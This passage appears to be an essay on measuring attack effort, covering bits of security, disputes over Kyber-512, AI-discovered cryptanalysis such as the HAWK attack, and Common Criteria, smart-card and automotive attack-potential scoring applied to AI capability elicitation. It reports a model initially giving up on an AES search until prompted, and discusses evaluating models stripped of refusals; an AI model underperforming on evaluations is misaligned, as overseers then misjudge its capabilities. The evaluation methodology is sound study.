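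Energy is a less disputable measure of work than a count of abstract operations. *Universal security* (Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, 2013) converts the effort of breaking a system into the amount of water that the same energy could bring to the boil. A 50-bit key corresponds to the water in an 80-litre shower, a 65-bit key to an Olympic swimming pool, and a 114-bit key to all the water on Earth. By extrapolation, AES-128 corresponds to the water on about 16,000 Earths. This puts every type of system on one scale and gives non-specialists some feel for the numbers. The result still depends on the hardware, because a more efficient chip uses less energy for the same search. The paper's key-size equivalents also differ somewhat from NIST's. It matches a 114-bit key with a 2,380-bit RSA modulus, whereas NIST rates a 2,048-bit modulus at 112 bits.

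The standard formal definition of security in bits omits work that an attacker does once and then reuses. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) starts from this definition, under which a system has b bits of security if no attack algorithm with a high chance of success runs in less than 2^b time. The definition covers every algorithm that exists, including any that contain an enormous table of precalculated results, but it does not count the work of producing the table.

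On that reading, AES-128, RSA-3072 and the widely used elliptic curve P-256 all have less than 128 bits of security. For P-256, an attacker with the right table of about 2^85 entries could find any private key in about 2^85 further steps. Building the table would take about 2^170 steps, far more than the 2^128 of an ordinary attack. Bernstein and Lange don't regard this as a danger to anyone. They object to the definition because it ignores the work of building the table, and so ranks this attack ahead of the ordinary one, even though both are infeasible.

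The same trick is a real threat with smaller numbers. For the Logjam attack, published in 2015, researchers spent a week of heavy computation on one 512-bit group, a set of public numbers that many servers shared for agreeing on secret keys. They could then break individual connections that used the group in about a minute each. Both times are correct statements of the effort required. The 1999 Common Criteria table would have recorded them in two separate columns, but a single bit count can't show the difference.

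### Levels defined by a reference problem

When NIST asked for new public-key systems that could withstand quantum computers, it set five security categories, each tied to a familiar problem. It avoided stating the requirement purely in bits because nobody knew how fast or expensive quantum computers would be, or what new algorithms might appear. A system is in category 1 if breaking it takes at least as many resources as finding an AES-128 key by search. Categories 3 and 5 use AES-192 and AES-256 in the same way. Categories 2 and 4 use the work of finding two inputs with the same output for a 256-bit and a 384-bit hash function (a function that condenses data into a short fingerprint).

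The comparison between a new system and the reference problem has to hold for every measure of attack resources that NIST considers relevant in practice. If memory turns out to be expensive or quantum computers slow, both may become harder to attack, and the system can keep its category. But someone still has to do the comparison, and this has caused a long argument over Kyber-512.

Kyber is a system for agreeing on secret keys, which NIST standardised in 2024 as ML-KEM. A version of it now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Kyber-512, the smallest version, is intended to meet security category 1, which has a threshold of about 2^143 gates on a conventional computer. Its designers estimated that the best attack would take about 2^151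 gates, but allowed that this could be wrong by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be as low as 2^135, which is below the threshold. In 2022 MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, described an improved attack and estimated its work factor at several bits below the threshold. Other cryptographers have since questioned the assumptions behind that type of attack.

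The comparison then depends heavily on how memory is counted. The designers' attack needs about 2^94 bits of it, far more than exists in the world, while a search for an AES key needs almost none. NIST argued that Kyber-512 is safely harder to break than AES-128 if the effort of fetching data from so large a memory is counted realistically. In 2023 Daniel Bernstein, who had co-designed a rival system, argued that NIST had multiplied two figures it should have added, and so had greatly overstated the attack's difficulty. NIST disagreed and left Kyber-512 in category 1.

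The two sides disagree about how to count the work in an attack that would need a machine nobody will build, and the choice of method changes the rating by tens of bits. Common Criteria evaluators have a similar problem when they disagree over whether access is "easy" or "moderate", although their ratings differ by at most a few points.

Bernstein has also criticized another part of the estimate. Kyber's hard problem involves a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its designers gave the grid a repeating algebraic structure to keep keys small. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes a statement in the official security analysis that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". The reliability of the analysis therefore depends on the attacks known when it was written.

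### The best known attack

That is true of every bit count that rests on cryptanalysis, and SIKE is the clearest example. It was a candidate in the same NIST process and was built on maps between elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea since 2011, and NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round in early July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken it using a theorem from 1997. Their program recovered a key from the category 1 version in about an hour on a single processor core, and from the category 5 version in less than a day.

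An hour on that processor is about 2^43 clock cycles, whereas the claimed work factor was 2^143 gates. The difference in units might account for twenty bits of the gap, but the other eighty or so were an error in the estimate. Breaking SIKE had required little effort all along, and the published figure reflected only the best attack known before July 2022.

AI has since begun to lower these figures too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key from HAWK-256, a small version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to restore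 their intended strength, and HAWK's main selling point was its efficiency. Its team withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had known of the attack since June.

Finding the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. The figure of 2^38 excludes that effort and measures only the work of running the attack once someone has it. Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that cryptographers already had. If so, the old figure was as high as 2^64 partly because people had put little effort into analyzing HAWK.

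The same Anthropic project produced an attack on a weakened AES with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type, a gain of eight to ten bits. It still takes 2^89 operations, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Green doubts that the speed-up is entirely real, since nobody can run an attack of that size to time it. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. By contrast, anyone can run the HAWK-256 attack and watch it recover a key.

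The model found the AES attack only after further elicitation. In the first runs it gave up, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher then told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas, and a few more short messages kept it from switching to an easier target. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic would have had an accurate record of a capable model failing to improve on the published attacks.

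Anthropic reports a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2^86 work. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, describes two ways to make RSA-1024, already on the bottom row of NIST's table, easier to attack. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against those methods.

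The most serious findings are still secret. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies have not named the algorithms or released their methods, but they ruled out any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have heard or inferred, including an unconfirmed report that P-256 is "broken".

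Cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if any attack beats its stated security level. An attack on P-256 that took 2^110 operations would count, even though nobody could carry it out. If the report that P-256 is broken is right, the 128 bits in NIST's table is too high, and only a small circle of people know whether the true figure is 110 or 40.

One public result from the same weeks is a quantum attack, released by Anthropic, that exploits the structure Kyber's analysis had set aside. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, examined the attack before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured blocks in the lattice is fixed, where n is the size of each block. In ML-KEM, n is 256. The "O" hides a large constant in the exponent. If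 the exponent were exactly log2(n), which is 8, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps and ML-KEM would be insecure, but CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against ML-KEM-512.

Older attacks therefore still take the least work, and the rating of ML-KEM-512 is unchanged. CIRG expects others to improve the new attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever extend it to the sizes people use.

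Anthropic also looked for better attacks with conventional computers on the main lattice systems and found none. CIRG asked AI companies to publish more about such searches, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptography has no customary unit for search effort, because bits of security describe the effort an attack requires. To express Anthropic's search effort in bits, someone would have to count the tokens or attempts it used and take the logarithm.

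## What adding scores assumes about effort

Cryptographers can add figures in bits because bits are logarithms, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Searching every AES-128 key takes 2^128 trials of 2^15 gate operations each, so the total is 128 + 15 = 143 bits.

Attack-potential points would work the same way if they were logarithms of cost. If every 3 points doubled the cost of an attack, using an expert, who scores 6 points, instead of a layman would quadruple the cost, whether the attack took a week or a year. This is reasonable for wages, since a wage bill is hours multiplied by an hourly rate. It makes less sense for equipment, because a €20,000 microscope adds €20,000 however long the attack takes.

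The time points, though, are much closer to linear than logarithmic. In the Common Criteria table, doubling the time adds 1 point to a one-week attack, 3 to a one-month attack and 6 to a two-month attack. One point corresponds to about a week of extra time at the start, ten days in the second, third and fourth months, and fifteen days in the fifth and sixth. If the points in every column were proportional to cost, adding them would give the total cost of the attack. That would suit equipment but not expertise, since an expert would add the same amount to the cost of a week's work as to that of six months' work.

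### Implied exchange rates

The verdict depends only on the total score, so the table implies a rate at which each factor trades against time. An attack that lasts one week scores 1 point for time. Each row below lists a change and, in the last column, how long that attack would have to last to add the same number of points. The fractions are interpolated between entries.

| Change to a one-week attack | Points added | Equivalent length |
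|---|---|---|
| Proficient attacker instead of a layman | 3 | 1 month |
| Expert instead of a layman | 6 | 2 months |
| Restricted instead of public information | 3 | 1 month |
| Sensitive instead of public information | 7 | 2⅓ months |
| Critical instead of public information | 11 | 3⅔ months |
| Difficult instead of unlimited access | 10 | 3⅓ months |
| Specialised instead of standard equipment | 4 | 1⅓ months |

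Under this scoring, an expert is worth about two months of a layman's time on short and long attacks alike, so the ratio between their times shrinks as attacks get longer. An attack that takes an expert a week gets the same score as one that takes a layman two months, almost nine times as long. One month for an expert scores the same as three for a layman, and two months for an expert the same as four for a layman, only twice as long. The annex gives no reason for this pattern, and one might expect experts to save more time on long attacks than on short ones.

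Very different attacks can have the same total. A layman who needs four months (13) and easy access (1) scores 14, as does an expert (6) who needs sensitive design information (7) and one week (1). Both attacks are in the Moderate band, and a product open to either would fail AVA_VAN.4. But any patient amateur could carry out the first, while the second needs a skilled attacker with a source inside the developer. The developer could stop the second attack by guarding its documents better, but not the first.

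### Adding ranks

Labels such as "proficient" and "expert" form an ordinal scale, so their order doesn't establish that the step between them is worth 3 points, or that it equals the step from public to restricted information. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes this objection to risk matrices, which are tables that combine frequency and severity ratings into a priority. Addition and multiplication aren't defined on an ordinal scale. People readily multiply 3 by 1 even when the numbers only stand for labels such as "high risk" and "low severity", which nobody would try to multiply as words.

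In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car's ranks are 2 for amount and 3 for frequency, and the plane's are 4 and 1. Multiplying the ranks gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the car loses 26 litres a year (Krisper gives 100, apparently a slip) and the plane loses 200. Adding the ranks would have been better because both scales are roughly logarithmic. Each vehicle would then get 5, which is still wrong but doesn't put the car first.

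Adding scores works less well when one scale is linear and another is logarithmic, because a step that adds a fixed amount of effort then counts as much as a step that multiplies the total. Attack potential probably has this problem, since its points for time rise nearly linearly with time, while greater expertise multiplies the wage bill.

This, together with the cap on time, can give the cheaper of two attacks the higher score, as some invented prices show. A layman on €20 an hour who works full-time for five years costs about €192,000, and the attack scores 19 (Moderate). An expert on €150 an hour who needs one month and 100 smart cards at €5 each costs €24,500, and the attack scores 6 + 4 + 10 = 20 (High). A product vulnerable only to the expert's attack could get a certificate at AVA_VAN.4, but one vulnerable only to the layman's attack could not. Money is not the only measure of effort,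 though, and few attackers would wait five years.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of risk matrices, Cox (2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Krisper also reports Cox's finding that a matrix can do worse than random choice when its factors are negatively correlated. This matters for attack potential because expertise and time can replace each other, so attacks that need experts will often take less time. When one factor rises as the other falls, the ranking of attacks depends on the points assigned to each, whereas almost any choice of points gives the same ranking when the factors rise and fall together.

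Cox's minimum requirement is that every item in the lowest class really is lower than every item in the highest. Attack potential may well meet it, since a Basic attack scores at least 16 points below a Beyond High one. The order of attacks in neighbouring bands is much less certain.

### The defence of expert-made scores

Some defenders of scores like these accept that the arithmetic is mostly invalid. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3 turned labels into numbers, such as 0.62 for an attack from an adjacent network, and put them through an equation with a term raised to the 15th power. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) agreed with critics, who had included Spring, that most such arithmetic is invalid. They argued that it is still acceptable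 if people use the scores only to rank flaws, and that the equation then needs testing rather than justifying.

For the test, 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 types of flaw, which covered 90% of those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Each expert sorted the types by comparing two at a time, and a voting procedure merged the 12 results. Mell and colleagues then looked for the set of scores that followed the merged order and was closest to the published ones. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one type was in the wrong severity band, with a published score of 6.8 (Medium) instead of 7.2 (High).

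The test favored CVSS, because many sets of scores would have fitted the experts' order and the comparison used one chosen for its closeness to CVSS. The experts also came from the group whose opinion the equation was designed to reproduce, so the result doesn't show that their opinion about severity is right.

For version 4, the maintainers made a ranking first and then assigned the numbers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how they sorted 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups in pairs. They ranked the groups with Elo, the method that rates chess players from their game results. The difference between two groups' Elo scores predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other. Five members then marked where each severity band should begin, and the maintainers averaged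 their choices.

The same procedure could work for attack potential. The general table allows only 2,560 combinations, not counting those where the window of opportunity is "none". But the annex contains no such comparison, so its points lack even the support that CVSS has.

Some evidence supports simple sums. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, cites a large body of research in which simple linear models, even without weights, generally did better than experts' direct judgments. One likely reason is that a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same problem. Bryant's own models, though, predict the probability that an attack will succeed, and testers can check that prediction. He objects to ratings such as "moderate" because no test result could prove them wrong.

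Adding points is therefore a defensible way to sort attacks into broad bands, provided someone checks the sorting. It doesn't justify treating a 20-point attack as twice as hard as a 10-point one, or relying on a one-point difference at a threshold.

### Rules for different kinds of effort

Research on attack trees offers alternatives to adding everything. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and basic steps at the bottom. Where branches meet, the attacker needs either all of them or any one of them. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) sets out common rules for cost, time and probability, and *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) gives one for the number of experts. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally treats steps that have to happen in order.

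| Quantity | Steps in sequence | Steps at the same time | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Add | Take the longest | Take the shortest |
| Money | Add | Add | Take the cheapest |
| Number of experts | Take the largest | Add | Take the smallest |
| Chance of success | Multiply | Multiply | Take the highest |

Two attack steps done in sequence take longer than either alone, but one expert can do both. If the steps happen at the same time, the attack takes less time but needs more people.

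The Common Criteria method also uses more than one rule for combining effort. Evaluators total the time for all stages before looking up the points for time. If an attack needs several kinds of knowledge about the product, only the most closely guarded kind counts. Evaluators add points only across the five factors.

Four rules for that last step give different results for the two attacks that tied at 14. In the table below, the smooth maximum treats each point as doubling the effort and a factor with zero points as requiring none.

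| Rule | Layman, four months, easy access | Expert, one week, sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 14 |
| Maximum | 13 | 7 |
| Smooth maximum | 13.0 | 7.6 |
| Unsummed profile | Time 13, access 1 | Time 1, expertise 6, knowledge 7 |

Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is appropriate when the underlying quantities multiply. If an evaluator makes 2^6 attempts and each uses 2^20 tokens, the total is 2^26 tokens, and 6 + 20 = 26. Adding also works for the difficulty of successive steps if any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. If each of two steps works one time in four, both work one time in sixteen, so the attacker needs 16 tries on average, or 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

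Taking the maximum score works when a single part of the job determines the result. If two teams work at the same time, the job takes as long as the slower team does. If one person does every step, that person needs enough skill for the hardest one. But the maximum stays the same when the easier steps become harder, as long as none of them overtakes the hardest, so it can't measure total effort.

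**Smooth maximum.** This is the correct rule for adding costs whose scores are logarithms, as with steps in sequence. Suppose two steps cost C₁ and C₂, and their scores are s₁ = log₂ C₁ and s₂ = log₂ C₂. The attacker pays for both steps, so the total cost is 2^s₁ + 2^s₂, and its score is

S = log₂(2^s₁ + 2^s₂).

If s₁ is the larger score, this is the same as

S = s₁ + log₂(1 + 2^(s₂ − s₁)).

The second term is 1 when the two steps take equal effort and shrinks towards 0 as the difference in effort grows. With n steps, the total score exceeds the highest step score by at most log₂ n.

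For example, steps of 1,024 hours and 128 hours score 10 and 7. Together they take 1,152 hours, which scores 10.17. Adding the scores would give 17, which corresponds to 131,072 hours. SOLVE, a composite score already applied to AI systems, uses a smooth maximum.

The result depends on how many points represent a doubling of effort. If 3 points represented a doubling, the two attacks in the table would score 13.3 and 10.1. A designer therefore can't choose the right smooth maximum without knowing how much effort a point represents.

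The Common Criteria table resembles a smooth maximum, perhaps by accident. A second field of expertise raises an expert's score from 6 to 8, a second type of bespoke equipment raises the equipment score from 7 to 9, and a second specialised test bench raises it from 4 to 7. A smooth maximum would also add a small fixed number of points, here 2 or 3, for a second item that takes equal effort, instead of doubling the score.

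Bernstein also disputed which rule to use when he complained that NIST had multiplied two figures for Kyber-512 that it should have added. When the figures are expressed in bits, multiplying them means summing their bit values, while adding them means taking a smooth maximum of those values.

A profile keeps the factors separate instead of summing them, which helps when resources can replace one another and readers disagree about how much each should count. An organisation worried about insiders would judge the two 14-point attacks differently from one worried about hobbyists. But a profile often can't rank attacks. One attack is clearly easier only if it needs no more of any factor and less of at least one, which is true of neither 14-point attack.

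A profile of ratings can still lead to a verdict without being added into a total. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a set of decision tables from the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, maps a flaw's ratings to a severity band without calculating a numerical score. Writing such a table requires deciding what each combination of ratings means, but it doesn't require a single exchange rate between factors that holds everywhere.

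### The cheapest path

The first three rules are all wrong for resources that can replace one another, because an attacker doesn't use every alternative. Evaluators therefore score an expert's quick route and a less skilled attacker's slow route separately, and take the lower total.

The same reasoning applies to the whole product. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who can get a PIN by stealing a notebook or by intercepting transactions and breaking weak RSA encryption. Suppose the theft takes 20 hours, the interception 30 and the codebreaking 100. The fastest attack then takes min(20, 30 + 100) = 20 hours. Making the encryption ten times stronger wouldn't change this, but preventing the theft would raise it to 130.

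The minimum has to be the lowest total score of any complete attack. Taking the lowest value of each factor from the two 14-point attacks would give a total of 1, for an attack by a layman in one week with public information and unlimited access, but nobody has found such an attack. A report that gives the shortest time and the lowest cost separately can mislead in the same way, since the two figures may come from different attacks.

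Evaluators can also take the minimum only over the attacks they know. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji (2024), in *Towards Foundational Security Metrics*, consider it essentially impossible to capture every path through a system, because attackers keep inventing new ones. Even with a complete diagram, the search can be slow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that finding a minimal successful attack is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. (It is easy when no two branches share a step.)

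For AI, the alternatives are different elicitation methods. Suppose evaluators try to elicit one capability in three ways. Prompt rewriting fails after 100 hours, an agent scaffold succeeds after 40, and fine-tuning succeeds after 200. The effort required is at most 40 hours, while the effort spent is 340. The 300 hours spent on the other two methods don't make the capability any harder to elicit.

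That comparison works only if the successful methods reach the same level of performance. Otherwise evaluators need to compare both cost and performance. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) uses a Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on cost or damage without being worse on the other. Evaluators could replace damage with a capability score. If prompting reaches 30% for €100, a scaffold reaches 60% for €1,000 and fine-tuning reaches 50% for €2,000, only fine-tuning is off the front, because the scaffold scores higher for less money. But a fine-tuned model inside the scaffold might reach 80%, so evaluators should treat combinations as separate methods before dismissing any of their parts.

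A minimum also tends to fall as evaluators try more methods. Suppose the effort each method needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 bits, independently of the others. The lowest figure will average 15 bits after one method, 12 after four and 11 after nine. A model tested with nine methods would therefore look about 16 times easier to elicit than an identical model tested with one. To compare two models fairly, evaluators would have to try the same methods on both.

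## How attack ratings have worked for smart cards, cars and software

European laboratories have rated attacks on bank cards, passports and other smart cards for about two decades. In that time, the industry and its certifiers have reworked most of the scoring table. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the February 2025 version as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*. It replaces the general table for these products.

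### Finding an attack and repeating it

Unlike the current general method, the smart-card rules still score identification and exploitation separately. Identification ends with a script, and exploitation covers what a different attacker needs to follow that script on another card.

ENISA keeps the split because people who rely on certificates need both figures to manage their risks. A bank that learns of a weakness in its cards wants to know what the first researcher needed to develop the attack and what everyone else will need to repeat it once a script is on the internet.

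| Factor and levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month; over four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5; 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / multiple experts | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
| Samples: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
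| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / multiple bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |

A level above "critical", worth 9 points in identification, covers information that only a few individuals hold. Time and samples earn more points in exploitation, presumably because an attack that is slow to repeat or destroys the card each time is hard to use on many cards.

Evaluators add up the points in both columns. A card resists Basic attackers if its easiest known attack scores at least 16 points, Enhanced-Basic attackers at 21, Moderate at 25 and High at 31. In the general table, the highest level requires only 25 points, so readers need to know which table produced a score to interpret it.

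Suppose it takes three weeks for an expert to find an attack using restricted documents, 20 cards and specialised equipment. Identification scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 14. It then takes less than a day for a proficient attacker to follow the script with a few cards and the same equipment, so exploitation scores 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9. The total is 23, so the card can meet AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4.

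The verdict depends only on the total score, so it loses much of the distinction between finding an attack and repeating it. For example, finding an attack might take experts in several fields more than a month and require critical information, over a hundred cards and bespoke equipment, which scores 26 points. If a layman could then repeat it in an afternoon on an ordinary PC, exploitation would add 5 points, and the total of 31 would satisfy the highest level. The imbalance would appear in the laboratory's report but not on the certificate. The rules allow for this in one case, where finding the attack reveals a master key that all the cards share and exploitation scores zero. ENISA notes that treating every script as public is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share theirs.

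For an AI model, identification would mean finding a prompt, scaffold or fine-tuning recipe that brings out a capability, and exploitation would mean reusing that method. The effort required for each can differ greatly. For example, the attack on HAWK cost $100,000 in model use to find and far less to run.

Other types of product are scored on their own points scales. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), the equivalent for products such as the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, has the same two columns but gives an expert 2 points for identification instead of 5. Unlike the general annex, it also has a rule for counting time. Evaluators count hours of labour, with 8 to a day and 40 to a week, and divide by three any time when nobody has to be present, because a computer can work around the clock. A calculation that runs unattended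 for 30 hours therefore counts as 10 hours.

### Effort spent in the laboratory

Smart-card certifiers also have a norm for how much effort a laboratory should spend on testing, though they don't convert it into points. Testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, and testing software on a chip that already has a certificate should take one to three. A laboratory can deviate if it explains why to the certification body. The norm makes certificates more comparable, since a laboratory can't stop after a week and report that it found nothing.

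Evaluators score time by estimating how long the easiest attack would take, which may be more or less than the time they spent on it. They can award the points for "over four months" only if they extrapolate from measurements, not from intuition or a lucky success. For instance, they might know how many more power readings an attack needs and how fast they can collect them.

The developer can challenge any of these values before certification, and if the parties can't agree, the certification body decides. Outsiders see little of this process. ENISA describes attack methods only in general terms and refers readers to the certification bodies for reference ratings. The rules show what certifiers have learned to worry about, but they contain no figures on how often two laboratories give the same attack the same score.

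### Open samples

Three person-months is a short time in which to break a modern chip, so developers sometimes give evaluators special devices. An "open sample" lets the evaluator run test software that bypasses some protections. A "sample with known secrets" has a key that the evaluator knows or chooses, so the evaluator can check at once whether an attack has recovered it.

Open samples help a lot with light attacks. A flash at the right spot and moment can make a chip skip a security check, but the attacker has to search through many positions, timings and energies, and a well-protected card may disable itself when it detects an attempt. With an open sample, the evaluator can scan for weak spots without losing the device, then try the most promising ones on the real product.

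A real attacker wouldn't have the sample, so evaluators calculate the score twice. First, they score the attack they carried out and add points for the sample: 0 if anyone can get one, 2 if the developer hands them out under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if only specific teams have them and 9 if they never leave the developer. Then they estimate the score for doing the attack without the sample. The final rating is normally the lower of the two.

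For example, an expert with specialised equipment might find an attack in three weeks using a closely held open sample. Identification scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, plus 5 for the sample, for a total of 16. Without the sample, the expert might need more than four months and over a hundred cards, which raises the time score to 6 and adds 3 for the cards, for a total of 17. The evaluator uses the lower total, 16. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they aren't.

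An exception applies to attacks that would be impractical without the sample. If such samples are not public and the developer formally asserts that users can't reach the same function on devices in the field, the evaluator discards the calculation with the sample and the product counts as resistant. The result then depends largely on an untested estimate of what an outsider could do. ENISA warns that evaluators who underestimate how much a sample helped them could fail a product unfairly.

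Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", devices already on sale that share features with the target but have fewer protections, because an attacker might practise on one instead. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has publicly pointed out that it could be used this way, the sample gets 2 points for the effort of working that out.

AI evaluators are in a similar position when a developer gives them a model without its usual refusals, or lets them fine-tune it. They would understate the effort an outsider needs if they ignored this special access, but dismissing the result because outsiders lack it would overlook leaks and similar models with downloadable weights. The smart-card rules are one way to score both possibilities, although the points for a guarded sample are set by convention, like the rest.

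### Ratings that fall with age

A passport or identity card is usually valid for ten years. The smart-card industry association Eurosmart (2022) calls "security erosion" over that time inevitable, because researchers keep finding new weaknesses in the chip and its software. Attacking the card takes less effort as time passes, even though the card and its certificate stay the same.

The scoring rules allow for this at the next evaluation. The time and expertise needed to develop a new type of attack earn points at first, but those points disappear once certification bodies declare the attack "mature". SOG-IS's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, the parent document from a group of European certification authorities, assumes that national bodies will agree on the date, because otherwise the same card could pass in one country and fail in another. In the earlier example, suppose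 the method has matured and a proficient attacker can adapt it to the card within a week. Identification falls from 14 points to 10 and the total from 23 to 19, so the card no longer meets AVA_VAN.3.

Equipment gets cheaper as well. ENISA classifies tools mainly by purchase price. Those that cost up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialised, and more expensive ones are bespoke. ENISA expects to revise its tables from time to time as computing power grows and new tools appear.

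In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (2009), José Francisco Ruiz Gualda, an evaluator at a Spanish laboratory, argued that certifiers were too slow to keep up with public knowledge. He contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources and varying expertise, with attackers "in the street", who can draw on experts and take as much time as they like. The evaluation method at the time didn't expect evaluators at the two lowest levels to know about specific conference papers or university theses. An attacker could read these, so a score that assumed otherwise would be too high.

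Ruiz Gualda thought the mismatch was worst for products that anyone can buy and study. Where access is restricted, a laboratory has the advantage because it gets the product and its documents from the developer. The slides contain no measurements, but later smart-card rules address part of the complaint. Evaluators must now rate an attack as if someone outside the laboratory were carrying it out, and distinguish procedures that only they have from those available to everyone.

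### How far publication moves a car's rating

Carmakers use a version of the same table. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, gives it as one of three example methods for judging how feasible an attack is. The total determines a rating of high (0–13 points), medium (14–19), low (20–24) or very low (25 or more), where "high" means the attack is easy. This version doesn't score identification and exploitation separately, so the analyst has to decide whether to score the first attacker or one who follows published instructions.

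In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) calculated how much this choice matters. They scored four kinds of physical attack on vehicle electronics without specific protections, using factor levels they derived from published attacks.

| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower, difficult access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 13 (high) |
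| Disturbing the voltage to get past an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Inferring a key from power consumption | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Using an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a start-up check | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 21 (low) |

Publishing the electromagnetic attack removes 16 points from its score, all of them for time. The high, medium and low bands are only 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so the rating moves from very low to high without any change to the car. Access can add up to 10 points, depending on whether the attacker owns the vehicle or must remove a part from someone else's and put it back unnoticed. With moderate access, the published attack scores 15, which is medium. The same attack can therefore receive any of the four ratings, depending on publication and access.

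The coarse time scale accounts for some of that swing. The vehicle table jumps from 4 points for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. If the first attacker needed six weeks, the general Common Criteria table would give 7 points for time, and publication would remove 6 points instead of 16. Finer steps would make the ratings more stable, though an attack near a threshold could still change band.

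The other two methods in the standard avoid this instability by ignoring the quality of the protection. One assigns "very low" to anything that needs physical access. The other uses the CVSS exploitability formula, in which a physical attack can score at most 0.91, while "very low" extends up to 1.05. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components, all of them successful and all physical, and found that both methods would have rated every one as very low. (They chose successful attacks, so the exercise can't show how often a method makes a secure component look weak.)

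They recommend scoring a follower unless there is evidence that each new unit needs the full investigation again. They also give no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated, and a description of the protections isn't enough. In their worked example, a key inside a security module scores 8 without evidence and 27 once the supplier provides a summary of its tests.

Analysts can discard an attack before scoring it if another attack needs no more of any factor and does at least as much damage. If a debug port is open, for example, an attacker can read a key with ordinary tools and has no reason to spend days measuring power consumption.

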